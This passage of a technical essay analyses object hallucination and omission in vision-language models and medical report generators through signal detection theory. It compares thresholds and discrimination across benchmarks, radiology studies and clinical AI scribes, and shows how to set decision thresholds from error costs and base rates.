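CHAIR_s = 1 − (1 − q)^n

If each named object has an independent probability q = 0.1 of being false, the chance that a description contains at least one false object is 10% when it names one object and 61% when it names nine. CHAIR_i also improves when descriptions are shorter, if the model names its highest-confidence objects first.

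*HallE-Control* (Zhai, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reports an extreme case in which InstructBLIP had a CHAIR_s of only 1.4%, but its captions averaged 2.3 words and 0.8 objects. LLaVA-13B scored 60.6% with captions of 90 words. InstructBLIP's apparent advantage nearly disappeared on a second test that asked for detail, where both models wrote about 108 words and InstructBLIP scored 72% to LLaVA-13B's 79%. Length wasn't the only difference between the tests, because the second used different photographs and had GPT-4 identify the invented objects.

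Zhai and colleagues therefore report coverage as well, meaning the share of a picture's labelled objects that the caption mentions.

### A dial for guessed objects

Zhai and colleagues also built an explicit control over how much a model guesses. It changes the model's final internal state e to

e′ = e + εWe

where W is a trained matrix and ε is a setting between −1 and +1. They trained W on two sets of captions. At ε = −1, the captions contained only objects that a separate image-tagging model had detected. At ε = +1, they also contained objects that the tagger had missed, which a captioning model would probably have to guess from context.

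Changing the control setting from +1 to −1 on a 7B LLaVA model lowered CHAIR_i from 26.6% to 20.9% and the number of objects per caption from 9.7 to 8.0. Invented objects therefore fell from about 2.6 to 1.7 per caption. Coverage rose from 32.8% to 33.9%, although a stricter threshold alone should have reduced it. The captions also grew from 109 words to 134, even though they mentioned fewer objects. The test used only 100 photographs, too few to detect a small loss of coverage.

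The paper's main result, a 44% reduction in hallucination, comes from a related model that puts brackets around the objects it is guessing. The brackets are informative, since 64% of the bracketed objects were false, compared with 17% of the rest. But the 44% figure apparently counts bracketed objects as mentioned and never as invented. If false objects in brackets are counted as invented, about 26% of all the objects were false, almost the same as the 25% for the unmodified model. The brackets are still useful, because they marked nearly half of the false objects.

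### Length or context

Chen and colleagues found, when testing hallucination detectors, that invented objects tend to come late in a caption. This may be because errors accumulate as the text grows, or context may matter more than length. Zheng, Qian and colleagues tested these explanations against each other in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* (ICCV 2025). For 500 COCO photographs and three models, they recorded each object's position as a fraction of the response's length.

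They then cropped each photograph to a central square with about a third of the area and labelled it again. In a separate test, they put two sentences describing the picture into the prompt and asked for other details. Both changes made invented objects appear earlier in the descriptions, and adding more descriptive sentences to the prompt made them appear earlier still. Zheng and colleagues conclude that a model starts to invent objects when it runs out of things it can recognise but the description still seems incomplete.

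Detection theory suggests a similar explanation. If a model mentions the objects with the strongest evidence first, each later sentence has to rely on weaker evidence, so asking for a long description works like asking for a lower threshold. The cropping test supports this explanation better than the prompt test does, because cropping adds no text. Extra sentences in the prompt lengthen the text the model has processed, so an explanation based on accumulated length could predict the same shift. Neither test rules out a smaller effect of length itself.

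When the researchers gave the models five different prompts per picture, about 70% of the invented mentions were of objects that appeared in more than one response. Something about the picture makes the models likely to invent particular objects each time.

Their remedy uses this. After the model finishes a description, they append "There is also" and let it continue, which tends to produce an invented object. They then flag earlier objects for which the model attended to the picture in a similar way as it did for the invented one. For LLaVA-1.5, this separated invented objects from real ones with an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.71 for position alone. They also ask the model to imagine what lies outside the frame. They then use a version of contrastive decoding to make all the suspect objects less likely.

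On COCO captions, this lowered LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR_s from 52.2% to 41.6% with greedy decoding. Coverage (80.3% to 80.1%) and length (101 words to 100) hardly changed.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Instruction-Visual Binding Weakens*, instead measure how much the picture affects the next word's dependence on the user's instruction at each step. When this falls well below its running average, they choose another likely word and feed back a stored copy of the model's state from before it began writing. Both papers report results on AMBER, a benchmark that measures both invented objects and coverage. Each cell gives the values before and after the fix.

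| Paper | Model | Invented share of objects | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 11.2% → 8.0% | 50.2% → 51.5% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Qwen2-VL | 6.6% → 5.6% | 71.8% → 70.9% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Janus Pro 7B | 6.3% → 5.4% | 65.6% → 66.5% |
| Hu and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 7.3% → 5.5% | 50.9% → 51.8% |
| Hu and colleagues | InstructBLIP | 18.5% → 7.4% | 53.5% → 53.6% |

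In four of the five rows, the invented share fell and coverage rose slightly, a combination that a stricter threshold wouldn't normally produce. Qwen2-VL lost some coverage, so a stricter threshold could explain part of its improvement. An older method that contrasts two instructions raised Qwen2-VL's coverage to 74.9% and its invented share to 8.2%, as a more liberal threshold would. The two papers' baseline scores for LLaVA-1.5 differ by more than most of the improvements, so their results can't be safely compared.

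### What a CT report leaves out

Radiology reports are better for studying omissions, because an abnormality usually matters enough to mention. CT-RATE, a collection of chest CT scans with reports, also has labels for 18 abnormalities. Each generated report can therefore be scored as answers to 18 yes/no questions, which makes hit and false-alarm rates well defined again. However, the labels come from the original reports, so "present" means that the radiologist mentioned the finding.

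*SelfCue* (Liang, Yang et al., 2026) measured how well the 18 findings could be detected at each stage of a report generator. Probes had an average AUROC of 0.848 on the image encoder's output and 0.839 to 0.848 throughout the language model. A text classifier that gives each finding a probability had an AUROC of 0.739 on the finished report. Gaps were similar in size with another encoder and another language model. Liang and colleagues conclude that the generator loses information when it turns its internal state into words.

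The drop in AUROC is weaker evidence for this than it seems. A probe gives a graded score, whereas a report mostly either mentions a finding or doesn't. For a plain yes/no answer, the AUROC is (H + 1 − FA)/2. If two normal distributions with equal spread have an AUROC of 0.848, their d′ is about 1.45, and applying the best single threshold reduces the AUROC to 0.77. Much of the drop could therefore come from forcing graded evidence into a yes or a no. The actual loss from this is probably smaller, since words such as "mild" or "possible" keep some of the grading.

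Their remedy starts with a list of the findings that the probe rates as likely. A version of the generator trained to accept such lists then runs twice for each word, once with the list in its prompt and once without. The method combines the two sets of logits as in visual contrastive decoding, with α = 1, except that the extra information comes from the probe, which was trained on labelled scans. The table gives averages over the 18 findings, of which a scan had 3.4 on average.

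| System | F1 at a fixed threshold | Best F1 | Precision | Recall | Findings mentioned per scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 0.395 | 0.482 | 0.509 | 0.338 | 2.37 |
| List in the prompt | 0.430 | 0.514 | 0.590 | 0.365 | 2.01 |
| List and contrast (SelfCue) | 0.481 | 0.542 | 0.577 | 0.452 | 2.40 |
| Retrained on SelfCue's reports | 0.462 | 0.534 | 0.580 | 0.434 | 2.25 |

F1 at a fixed threshold counts a finding as reported when the text classifier gives it a probability above 0.5, so it measures the reports as a doctor would receive them. Best F1 uses the threshold that gives the highest score for each finding, so it mainly measures how well the reports rank the scans. If two generators rank scans equally well but one mentions findings more readily, their fixed-threshold F1 will differ but their best F1 will not. Best F1 is also an upper bound that no reader can obtain,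 because choosing the thresholds requires the correct labels and they are applied to text that is already written.

SelfCue mentions almost the same number of findings per scan as the original generator, but its precision and recall are both higher. It therefore replaces some false findings with real ones, rather than only changing how often the generator mentions findings.

Adding the contrast step to the list in the prompt raises recall from 0.365 to 0.452, while precision falls only from 0.590 to 0.577. For findings on the list, it increases the share mentioned from 70% to 90% when they are present and from 61% to 86% when they are absent. d′ stays at about 0.2, so for listed findings the contrast step acts as a lower threshold. Precision changes little because SelfCue now mostly reports what the probe listed, and the probe's own precision is 0.574.

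Liang and colleagues chose the settings on the same scans they report, but the gain was about the same when they used held-out training scans. The retrained generator keeps most of the improvement without a list or a second pass. With the true labels as the list, F1 rose to 0.869, so the generator includes most of what is on the list, and the main limit is the probe's errors.

### Deciding finding by finding

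*Closing the Perception–Report Gap in Chest CT Reporting through Autoregressive Finding Decisions* (Lee, Janizek and Hong, November 2026) builds the list of findings into the generator. The model outputs "yes" or "no" for each of the 18 findings, then writes structured notes and finally the report. It generates all of this as one sequence, so the report can draw on the yes-or-no outputs.

A model trained in the usual way learns to answer "yes" when the probability of a finding exceeds one half, which suits accuracy but misses many rare findings. Lee and colleagues multiply the training penalty on positive answers by a weight w. If the true probability of a finding is η, the best answer for the model to learn is a "yes" probability of

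q = wη / (wη + 1 − η)

This exceeds one half when η is above 1/(1 + w). For hiatal hernia, w is 4.88, so the model should report a hernia when the probability of one is above 17%. For pleural effusion, w is 1.18 and the threshold is 46%. They chose the weights to maximise F1 on training patients.

They tested the list and the weights separately, starting from the same partly trained model. When they tested the weights without the list, they applied them to the names of findings in the notes.

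| List of answers | Weights | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.542 | 0.524 | 0.594 |
| No | Yes | 0.539 | 0.504 | 0.604 |
| Yes | No | 0.505 | 0.680 | 0.435 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.592 | 0.556 | 0.664 |

With the list alone, the model reported findings conservatively. Adding the weights raised recall from 0.435 to 0.664 and lowered precision from 0.680 to 0.556, but changed the average AUROC of the answers by less than 0.002, so the weights changed almost only the threshold. Without weights, fitting thresholds on other patients raised the F1 of the answers from 0.508 at the default threshold to 0.610, so the answer probabilities already contained evidence for many of the omitted findings.

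The report closely follows the answers on the list. When the researchers changed a single "no" to "yes", the report mentioned the finding 92% of the time, even though the scan was the same. When they changed a "yes" to "no", only 5% of the reports still mentioned it. A wrong answer therefore tends to carry over into the report, as a fabrication if the answer was "yes" and as an omission if it was "no".

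A correct answer doesn't guarantee a correct description either. When the radiologist had placed a finding on one side of the body, the model described it as affecting both sides 51% of the time. In one example, the model reported all four labelled findings but called the upper abdominal organs normal. The radiologist had noted a fatty liver, which isn't on the list.

### Caution or a lossy readout

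Lee and colleagues also make a comparison that the AUROC figures lack, between each generator and a separate classifier trained on its visual tokens. They scored the classifier first with each finding reported in exactly as many scans as the generator reported it, and then with thresholds fitted on other patients. If the classifier does better at the same number of positive calls, the generator's readout has lost evidence about which scans contain the finding. Any further gain from changing the thresholds reflects how readily the generator reports findings.

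| Generator | Report's F1 | Classifier's F1, same number of positive calls | Classifier's F1, fitted thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the report directly | 0.393 | 0.476 | 0.603 |
| Writes notes first | 0.545 | 0.601 | 0.614 |
| Answers the weighted list first | 0.628 | 0.627 | 0.628 |

The generator that writes reports directly has a total F1 gap of 0.21, with about 0.08 due to a lossy readout and the other 0.13 to a conservative threshold. These shares are approximate because F1 can't be divided exactly by cause, but both faults are clearly present. Writing notes first removes most of the excess caution and leaves a gap of 0.07, nearly all from the readout. Training with the weighted list closes both gaps. It also raises the classifier's AUROC from 0.870 to 0.885, so it improved the visual evidence too.

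The omissions that Liang and colleagues repaired came mostly from the lossy readout, since recall rose without more findings being mentioned. Their original generator's threshold was probably also too strict, because it mentioned 2.4 findings per scan when 3.4 were present, and some of the 2.4 were false. The threshold caused almost all the omissions from the unweighted list. Hiatal hernia was a partial exception, because the weights also improved the ranking of scans for that finding.

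Some omissions have neither cause. Even with fitted thresholds, the classifiers' F1 was only about 0.6, so in many scans the evidence may be missing from the visual tokens, or the radiologist's report may not reliably describe the scan. None of the work described here makes an equivalent comparison for ordinary captions. Such a comparison would need a fixed list of objects and an instruction to mention every visible one, so that an object's low importance could no longer explain its omission.

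## Choosing a threshold when errors have unequal costs

Lee and colleagues chose the weights in their CT report generator to maximise F1, which ignores how much harm each error does. On a chest radiograph, a missed pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall) can be life-threatening, while a false alarm may take up a minute of a radiologist's time. But a false alarm does far more harm if it leads a doctor to insert a chest tube. Detection theory provides a way to calculate the best threshold from these harms and the base rate.

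### The best threshold

Let p be the probability that a finding is present, given the evidence. Let C_M be the cost of a miss and C_FA the cost of a false alarm, each compared with a right answer. A "yes" then has an expected cost of (1 − p)C_FA and a "no" has an expected cost of pC_M, so "yes" is the better answer when

p/(1 − p) > C_FA/C_M

Bayes' rule splits the odds on the left into two factors. One is π/(1 − π), where π is the base rate. The other is the likelihood ratio, or how many times more probable the evidence is when the finding is present than when it is absent. The model should therefore answer "yes" when the likelihood ratio exceeds

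β = [(1 − π)/π] × (C_FA/C_M)

This is the odds of absence times the ratio of the two costs. *Combining the unequal variance signal detection model with the health belief model*, a paper on treatment choices for tinnitus patients, states the same rule with benefits included, so a false alarm also costs the lost benefit of a correct rejection. If both distributions are normal with equal spread, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is d′ times the distance from the midpoint. The best threshold is then

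c = ln β / d′

Suppose a finding has a base rate of 2%, the model's d′ is 2, and a miss costs 50 times as much as a false alarm. The odds of absence are 49 to 1, so β is 49/50, or 0.98, and c is −0.01. The rarity of the finding raises the best threshold, the high cost of a miss lowers it, and here the two effects almost cancel out. The table gives the best threshold for several cost ratios, with results for 10,000 scans, 200 of which contain the finding.

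| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | d′ | Best c | Findings caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.95 | 34 | 16 | 69% |
| 10 | 2 | 0.79 | 116 | 356 | 25% |
| 50 | 2 | −0.01 | 169 | 1,579 | 10% |
| 50 | 3 | −0.01 | 187 | 663 | 22% |

In the third row, only one alarm in ten is true, yet this threshold gives the lowest total cost. With the threshold in the first row, most alarms would be true, but the model would miss 166 of the 200 findings and the total cost would be about 2.6 times as high. A large share of false alarms therefore does not by itself show that a threshold is wrong. Better discrimination, as in the last row, reduces both kinds of error.

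In terms of probability, the same rule is that the model should answer "yes" whenever p exceeds C_FA/(C_FA + C_M), which is 1/51, or about 2%, in this example. In Swets and colleagues' mammography example, the radiologist called for follow-up at a 5% probability of cancer, acting as if a missed cancer were 19 times as bad as a false alarm. Lowering the cutoff to 2% raises that to 49 times. A hospital using calibrated probabilities only has to choose the cost ratio, but one using a raw score also needs the base rate.

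When the distributions differ in spread, the likelihood-ratio rule still holds, but the formula for c no longer applies. If the present distribution is 1.5 times as wide as the absent one and d_a is 2, then at the best threshold in the example, the model detects 81% of the findings, and 13% of its alarms are true.

### Six models on chest radiographs

Wang and Li (2026), in *HalluCXR*, tested six models on 856 chest radiographs from 220 patients. 153 were normal, and the rest had one or more of 12 findings. For each one, every model described the image, answered a yes/no question about one finding, and listed possible diagnoses, producing 15,408 outputs in total. A program then compared the findings in each output with labels that other software had extracted from the radiologists' reports.

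Depending on the model, 62% to 82% of outputs contained at least one fabrication or omission. Fabrications were most frequent for three common findings: lung opacity (29.6%), pleural effusion, or fluid around the lungs (28.2%), and an enlarged heart (24.1%). Omissions were most frequent for three rare ones: fractures (75.0%), pneumothorax (71.2%), and an enlarged cardiomediastinum, the central part of the chest that includes the heart (79.8%).

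Wang and Li suggest that the models learned this pattern from how often each finding appears in their training data. A model optimized only for accuracy would behave similarly, because the formula sets a stricter threshold for rarer findings when both kinds of error count equally. A strict threshold is a poor choice for pneumothorax, where a miss can be dangerous. But a low hit rate doesn't prove that the threshold is strict, since a small pneumothorax may be hard to detect, and only 21 of the radiographs had one.

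The yes/no questions show the models' thresholds more directly. Qwen2-VL had a hit rate (H) of 20.8% and a specificity (1 − FA) of 88.8%. For the other models in the table, H and FA can be calculated from the published error rates and balanced accuracies, given that the correct answer to about 79% of the questions was "yes".

| Model | Wrong answers | H | FA | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 29.8% | 0.67 | 0.19 | 1.3 | 0.2 |
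| BiomedCLIP | 27.6% | 0.71 | 0.23 | 1.3 | 0.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 20.8% | 0.98 | 0.93 | about 0.6 | about −1.8 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 20.9% | 1.00 | 1.00 | – | – |
| Qwen2-VL | 65.0% | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

Gemini 3 Flash and LLaVA-NeXT made the fewest errors because they answered "yes" almost every time and "yes" was usually right. Qwen2-VL made the most errors because it usually answered "no", although its discrimination was only slightly worse than Gemini's. On a ward where few patients have the finding, this ranking would reverse.

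These figures also undermine Wang and Li's recommendation of yes/no questions as the most cost-effective first defence. They recommend them because error rates were much lower than for open descriptions, but LLaVA-NeXT's rate fell from 82% to 21% because it answered "yes" to every question.

### Warning signs in the output

The models' stated confidence predicted their errors poorly. Qwen2-VL stated 100% confidence in 89% of its responses, and 74% of those contained an error. Its expected calibration error was 0.725. Gemini 3 Flash had the lowest, at 0.113.

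Output length seemed to predict errors better, with an AUROC of 0.78 overall and 0.91 for InternVL2. Outputs with errors averaged 1,297 characters, and outputs without errors averaged 402. Much of this predictive power comes from mixing the three kinds of question, since answers to yes/no questions are short and can be wrong about only one finding. Within a single kind of question, the AUROC was 0.79 for lists of diagnoses, 0.65 for open descriptions and 0.45 for yes/no answers. As with captions, longer descriptions also contain more claims.

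The paper's figures for dangerous errors are weaker evidence. They come mainly from a language-model judge, which flagged between 36% and 80% of the outputs of five models as containing a dangerous error. In a sample of 210 outputs, the judge flagged 171 of the 172 that human annotators considered faulty, but also 34 of the 38 that they considered clean. Its F1 score was 0.907, compared with 0.90 for flagging every output.

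Wang and Li also report that the most severe errors occur on normal radiographs, with 52% rated dangerous compared with 27–44% for abnormal ones. These percentages appear to be shares of errors. As a share of all outputs, dangerous errors were more common on normal radiographs than overall for only three of the six models.

### A vote among models as a threshold

Wang and Li then combined the six models by reporting a finding only if at least k of them mentioned it. They also tried two weighted votes, one that gave more weight to models with lower calibration error and one that weighted each model by its past performance on each finding. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates.

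| Rule | False-alarm rate | Omission rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 model | 0.329 | 0.124 | 1.6 | −0.4 |
| At least 2 | 0.149 | 0.300 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| At least 3 | 0.054 | 0.530 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| At least 4 | 0.008 | 0.727 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Weighted by calibration | 0.099 | 0.358 | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| Weighted by finding | 0.050 | 0.519 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

The paper's headline result, an 84.8% cut in fabrication, is the difference between the first row and the last. The first row is a rule that repeats anything any of the six models mentions, so the cut is weak evidence of how a vote compares with one good model. Omissions rose from 12% to 52% while d′ stayed at 1.6, so requiring more votes mostly raises the threshold. Weighting the vote by calibration improved discrimination a little, catching about four more findings in every 100 than simple voting would at the same false-alarm rate.

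We can use the cost formula to choose among the simple votes. In this set, 13.5% of the possible findings were present. Requiring one vote is best if a miss is more than about 6.6 times as bad as a false alarm, two votes if it is 2.7 to 6.6 times as bad, and three if it is 1.5 to 2.7 times as bad. At this base rate, repeating every finding that any model mentions would do less harm than the calibration-weighted vote, which Wang and Li recommend for screening, if a miss is more than about 6.5 times as bad as a false alarm. At a base rate of 2%, a miss would have to be nearly 50 times as bad.

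### Scans where the models answer "yes" to nearly everything

In *Opportunities and Challenges of Visual Large Language Models in Imaging Diagnostics*, Nelles, Abou Zeid and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5 images from 100 brain MRI examinations of cancer patients. Half the examinations showed a metastasis, a tumour that had spread from elsewhere. Both models reported a lesion in all 50 of these, but they also reported one in 46 and 48, respectively, of the 50 examinations without a lesion, so their specificity was 8% and 4%.

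No cost ratio makes such answers useful, because a hospital could get the same result by treating every scan as positive. The difference between 50 hits and 46 false alarms could also be due to chance. The models' descriptions give somewhat better evidence that they detected anything. Claude named the correct side of the brain for 38 of the 50 metastases, more than guessing would likely produce. GPT-4o did so for 31, which could be due to guessing.

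Nelles and colleagues suspect that the patients' histories outweighed the images, since the models received the cancer diagnosis and the referring question as text. They did not test the models without this text, so the experiment can't confirm this suspicion. The prompt also asked for the size and location of any lesion, and each model received only one slice per type of image. Both models are now old.

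In a study of newer models, the prompt changed the hit rate by a factor of two or more. *Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models in Detection and Position Assessment* (Güzel, Özenbaş and Saravi, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 4,813 chest radiographs of patients with tubes and catheters. The researchers tried three prompts on a subset of 103 radiographs. GPT-4o detected 32% of breathing tubes with a short prompt and 80% with one that asked for step-by-step reasoning. For feeding tubes, its hit rate ranged from 24% to 85%. Some of this variation may be random, because GPT-4o's answers about these tubes agreed only weakly when the researchers repeated the same prompt.

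Discrimination varied a lot too. With the main prompt, Gemini detected 91% of breathing tubes with a false-alarm rate of 11%, which gives a d′ of about 2.6, while GPT-4o's d′ was about 1.0. Two radiologists who read 377 of the images had a balanced accuracy of 97% on breathing tubes, compared with 84% for Gemini, the best model.

For central venous catheters, which were in 98% of the pictures, all three models had higher false-alarm rates than hit rates. Güzel and colleagues attribute the low specificity to how common the catheters were. But each model processed each picture separately, and specificity depends only on the pictures without a catheter. A likelier cause is that nearly all of those 106 pictures showed some other tube, which made them hard to tell apart from pictures with a catheter. In a second collection with more varied pictures, specificity was 64–70%, compared with 9–28%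 in the first.

The prompt for Claude also included an instruction about costs, which was to classify a device's position as abnormal when uncertain. Claude still missed all 48 misplaced breathing and feeding tubes and 98% of the 347 misplaced catheters. The researchers did not test Claude without this instruction, but the instruction clearly did not produce a lenient threshold.

### Models and specialists

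*Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared reports from five specialised models with the radiologists' original reports for 478 emergency patients. Each patient's same-day CT scan served as the reference. The table gives results for the two most common findings, with d′ and c calculated from the published counts.

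| Reports by | Lung opacity: H / FA | d′ | c | Pleural effusion: H / FA | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 0.61 / 0.15 | 1.3 | 0.4 | 0.43 / 0.03 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| AIRead | 0.78 / 0.29 | 1.3 | −0.1 | 0.68 / 0.08 | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| MedGemma | 0.77 / 0.52 | 0.7 | −0.4 | 0.72 / 0.25 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| MAIRA-2 | 0.51 / 0.17 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.44 / 0.09 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| MedVersa | 0.39 / 0.13 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.48 / 0.03 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
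| Lingshu | 0.16 / 0.11 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.21 / 0.10 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

AIRead, a commercial model, discriminated about as well as the radiologists on both findings but reported them more readily. It detected lung opacity in 44 more patients than the radiologists did and raised 32 more false alarms. Its threshold was therefore better for these patients unless a false alarm was more than 1.4 times as bad as a miss. This may partly explain why three thoracic radiologists, who did not know the source of each report, rated 84.5% of AIRead's reports acceptable, compared with 74.3% of the original ones.

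The comparison probably makes AIRead look better than it is. The radiologists' reports had a median length of five words, so some omissions may have been deliberate, and a doctors' strike had increased the radiologists' workload for part of the period. The two senior authors hold shares and positions in the company that makes AIRead, although, according to the paper, a colleague without such ties controlled the data and analysis.

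The study also shows how much labels taken from reports can distort a benchmark such as *HalluCXR*. CT showed an enlarged heart in 75 patients. The radiologists' reports mentioned it for 16 of them, and AIRead reported it for 65. With those reports as the reference, at least 49 of AIRead's 65 correct claims would have counted as fabrications. The problem should be smaller with longer reports, but some of the fabrications that Wang and Li counted are probably real findings that the radiologist did not mention.

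Results were different for dental radiographs, where thresholds were similar but discrimination differed. In *Comparison of Multimodal Large Language Models and Oral and Maxillofacial Radiologists*, Çapar, Hasırcı and colleagues (2026) asked two specialists and three models about nine findings on 500 panoramic radiographs, using three-dimensional scans as the reference.

| Reader | H | FA | d′ | c | H for high-risk findings |
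|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist 1 | 0.92 | 0.07 | 2.9 | 0.1 | 0.93 |
| Specialist 2 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 2.7 | 0.1 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.83 | 0.11 | 2.2 | 0.1 | 0.78 |
| Gemini 3 | 0.79 | 0.10 | 2.1 | 0.2 | 0.71 |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 0.75 | 0.12 | 1.9 | 0.2 | 0.63 |

The models did worst on the finding that is most harmful to miss, calcium deposits in the carotid artery, which are a possible sign of stroke risk. Their hit rates were 46–68%, compared with about 90% for the specialists. The paper gives no false-alarm rates for single findings, so the low hit rates could equally be due to a strict threshold or weak evidence. The specialists could also magnify the images and adjust the contrast, which would help with small, faint deposits.

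### Doctors' thresholds

Doctors also differ in both discrimination and threshold. Pillong, Walzer and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Classification Patterns and Diagnostic Uncertainty in Parotid Ultrasound*, had five doctors and a final-year medical student judge whether 149 lumps in a salivary gland were malignant. Tissue samples showed that 47 were. Three of the examiners had the same hit rate, 72.3%, but their specificities were 85.3%, 64.7% and 59.4%. In the same order, their d′ values were 1.64, 0.97 and 0.83, and their c values were about 0.2, −0.1 and −0.2.

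Across the six examiners, c ranged from about −0.2 to 0.3. This range is narrow compared with that of the models in *HalluCXR* (−1.8 to 1.0), though the tasks were different. Several of the examiners' confidence intervals for c included zero, so the differences in threshold are less certain than those in discrimination.

The cost formula can also be used to infer a cost ratio from a threshold. Given the base rate of 32% and each examiner's d′ and c, the examiners' thresholds would be ideal if a missed cancer were only 1.3 to 2.5 times as bad as a false alarm. Most people would probably put the ratio higher. However, the thresholds may not reflect how the examiners weigh the two errors, because they may have assumed a different base rate and nobody's treatment depended on their answers.

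### Rare targets

People miss more targets when targets are rare. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, describe experiments in which miss rates rose from 10% to between 30% and 40% when the only change was that fewer pictures contained a target. Earlier work consistently found that this happens mainly because people adopt a stricter threshold, with little change in d′. If the evidence stays the same, the rise corresponds to a threshold shift of about 0.8 to 1.0 standard deviations. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that the effect also occurs in trained radiologists and airport screeners and is hard to reduce.

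Raising the criterion c when targets are rare is a shift in the right direction if misses and false alarms are equally bad. A drop in the base rate from 50% to 2% should raise c by (ln 49)/d′, or 1.95 for a d′ of 2. The shift becomes harmful when misses are much worse than false alarms, as in cancer screening. In North America, only three or four of every 1,000 women screened have breast cancer, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. Rewards can partly offset the effect of rarity, but *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that rarity had a stronger influence than reward when the two conflicted.

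The effect also depends on feedback. Caruso and colleagues cite a study of road hazards in which it appeared only when people learned after each trial whether they were right. In a mammography task, exaggerated feedback about misses made observers too lenient instead.

A model that reads each scan separately isn't influenced by earlier normal scans, so it should not become stricter during a shift as a person might. It also won't adapt when a hospital moves it from a test set where half the scans are abnormal to a ward where 2% are.

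A person who checks the model's work can still miss findings because they are rare. In the worked example, the model leaves about 8,250 scans unflagged, and 31 of them contain the finding. That is about four in 1,000, as rare as cancer in breast screening, so a radiologist who reviews those scans is likely to miss some of the 31.

### Clinical notes from recordings

Doctors increasingly use AI scribes, which record a consultation and draft the clinical note. Omissions and fabrications in these notes also have unequal costs, but measurements are still limited. In the pilot described in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes and checked 356 of them for omissions, hallucinations, accidental inclusions and bias. They rated each error from 0 to 5 by the harm it could do if nobody corrected it. The cost formula requires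 such ratings, but these cover only 4.7% of the notes.

*Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* reports that, in notes from simulated medication histories, a scribe given both video and sound got 36 of 2,160 pieces of information wrong and left out 10. These counts don't translate directly into costs. In one case, the scribe recorded a patient with a prawn allergy as having no known allergies. This error is counted as wrong content, but its effect is to omit the allergy. In another, the scribe replaced one drug in a combination product with a different drug, so the note contained an invented medicine and omitted a real one.

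Wrong content was more common than omission in that study, but *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* says that omissions are the most common error in other studies. The balance probably depends on the scribe, the kind of consultation and what the evaluators expect a note to include. Omissions may also be harder for a doctor to catch. The doctor can see an invented drug in the note but has to remember the conversation to notice a missing one. If so, a scribe should include doubtful items and mark them for checking.

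### Who should set the threshold

A developer can measure how well a model discriminates, but a hospital knows more about how common each finding is among its own patients. The costs of errors depend partly on values. *Combining unequal variance signal detection theory with the health belief model* proposes using benefits and costs to adjust the threshold when patients and clinicians decide on treatment together. Costs also differ between patients for medical reasons. Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015) point out in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* that a biopsy's outcome may be less predictable for one patient than for another.

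Setting a threshold for each patient is practical when a patient and a doctor discuss one decision, but less so when a model sorts thousands of scans before anyone has talked to the patients. The hospital would then have to choose a default threshold for each finding, ideally with advice from both patients and the radiologists who deal with the false alarms. Developers who build in a single threshold make this choice for everyone, often without stating how harmful they assume each kind of error to be.

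One model can serve uses where errors differ in severity if it provides a graded score. Suppose a hospital uses a model with a d′ of 2 to decide which scans a radiologist should read first. As before, 2% of scans have the finding and a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm. The hospital also uses the model as a check before an invasive procedure, where half the patients have the finding and a false alarm is five times as bad as a miss. The best c is about 0 for sorting and 0.8 for the check. Using the sorting threshold for both would raise the expected harm from errors in the check by 59%, and using the check's threshold for both would raise the expected harm in sorting by 46%.

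This requires access to the score. If a service returns only words, the hospital has to adjust the threshold through the prompt, which worked poorly in Güzel and colleagues' study and in the earlier tests on text models. Training weights like those of Lee and colleagues work better but fix the threshold until the next round of training. A vote among several models gives a few possible thresholds at several times the price. The model could also decline to answer in cases near the threshold and pass the scan to a person.

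Even with a score, one model may not be best for every use. When the evidence has unequal spread, the ROC curves of two models can cross, so that one is better at strict thresholds and the other at lenient ones. A hospital should compare models on its own scans, at the threshold it plans to use. To estimate a hit rate of about 84% to within five percentage points, it needs around 200 scans that contain the finding. At a base rate of 2%, it would have to collect about 10,000 scans and establish the right answer for each.
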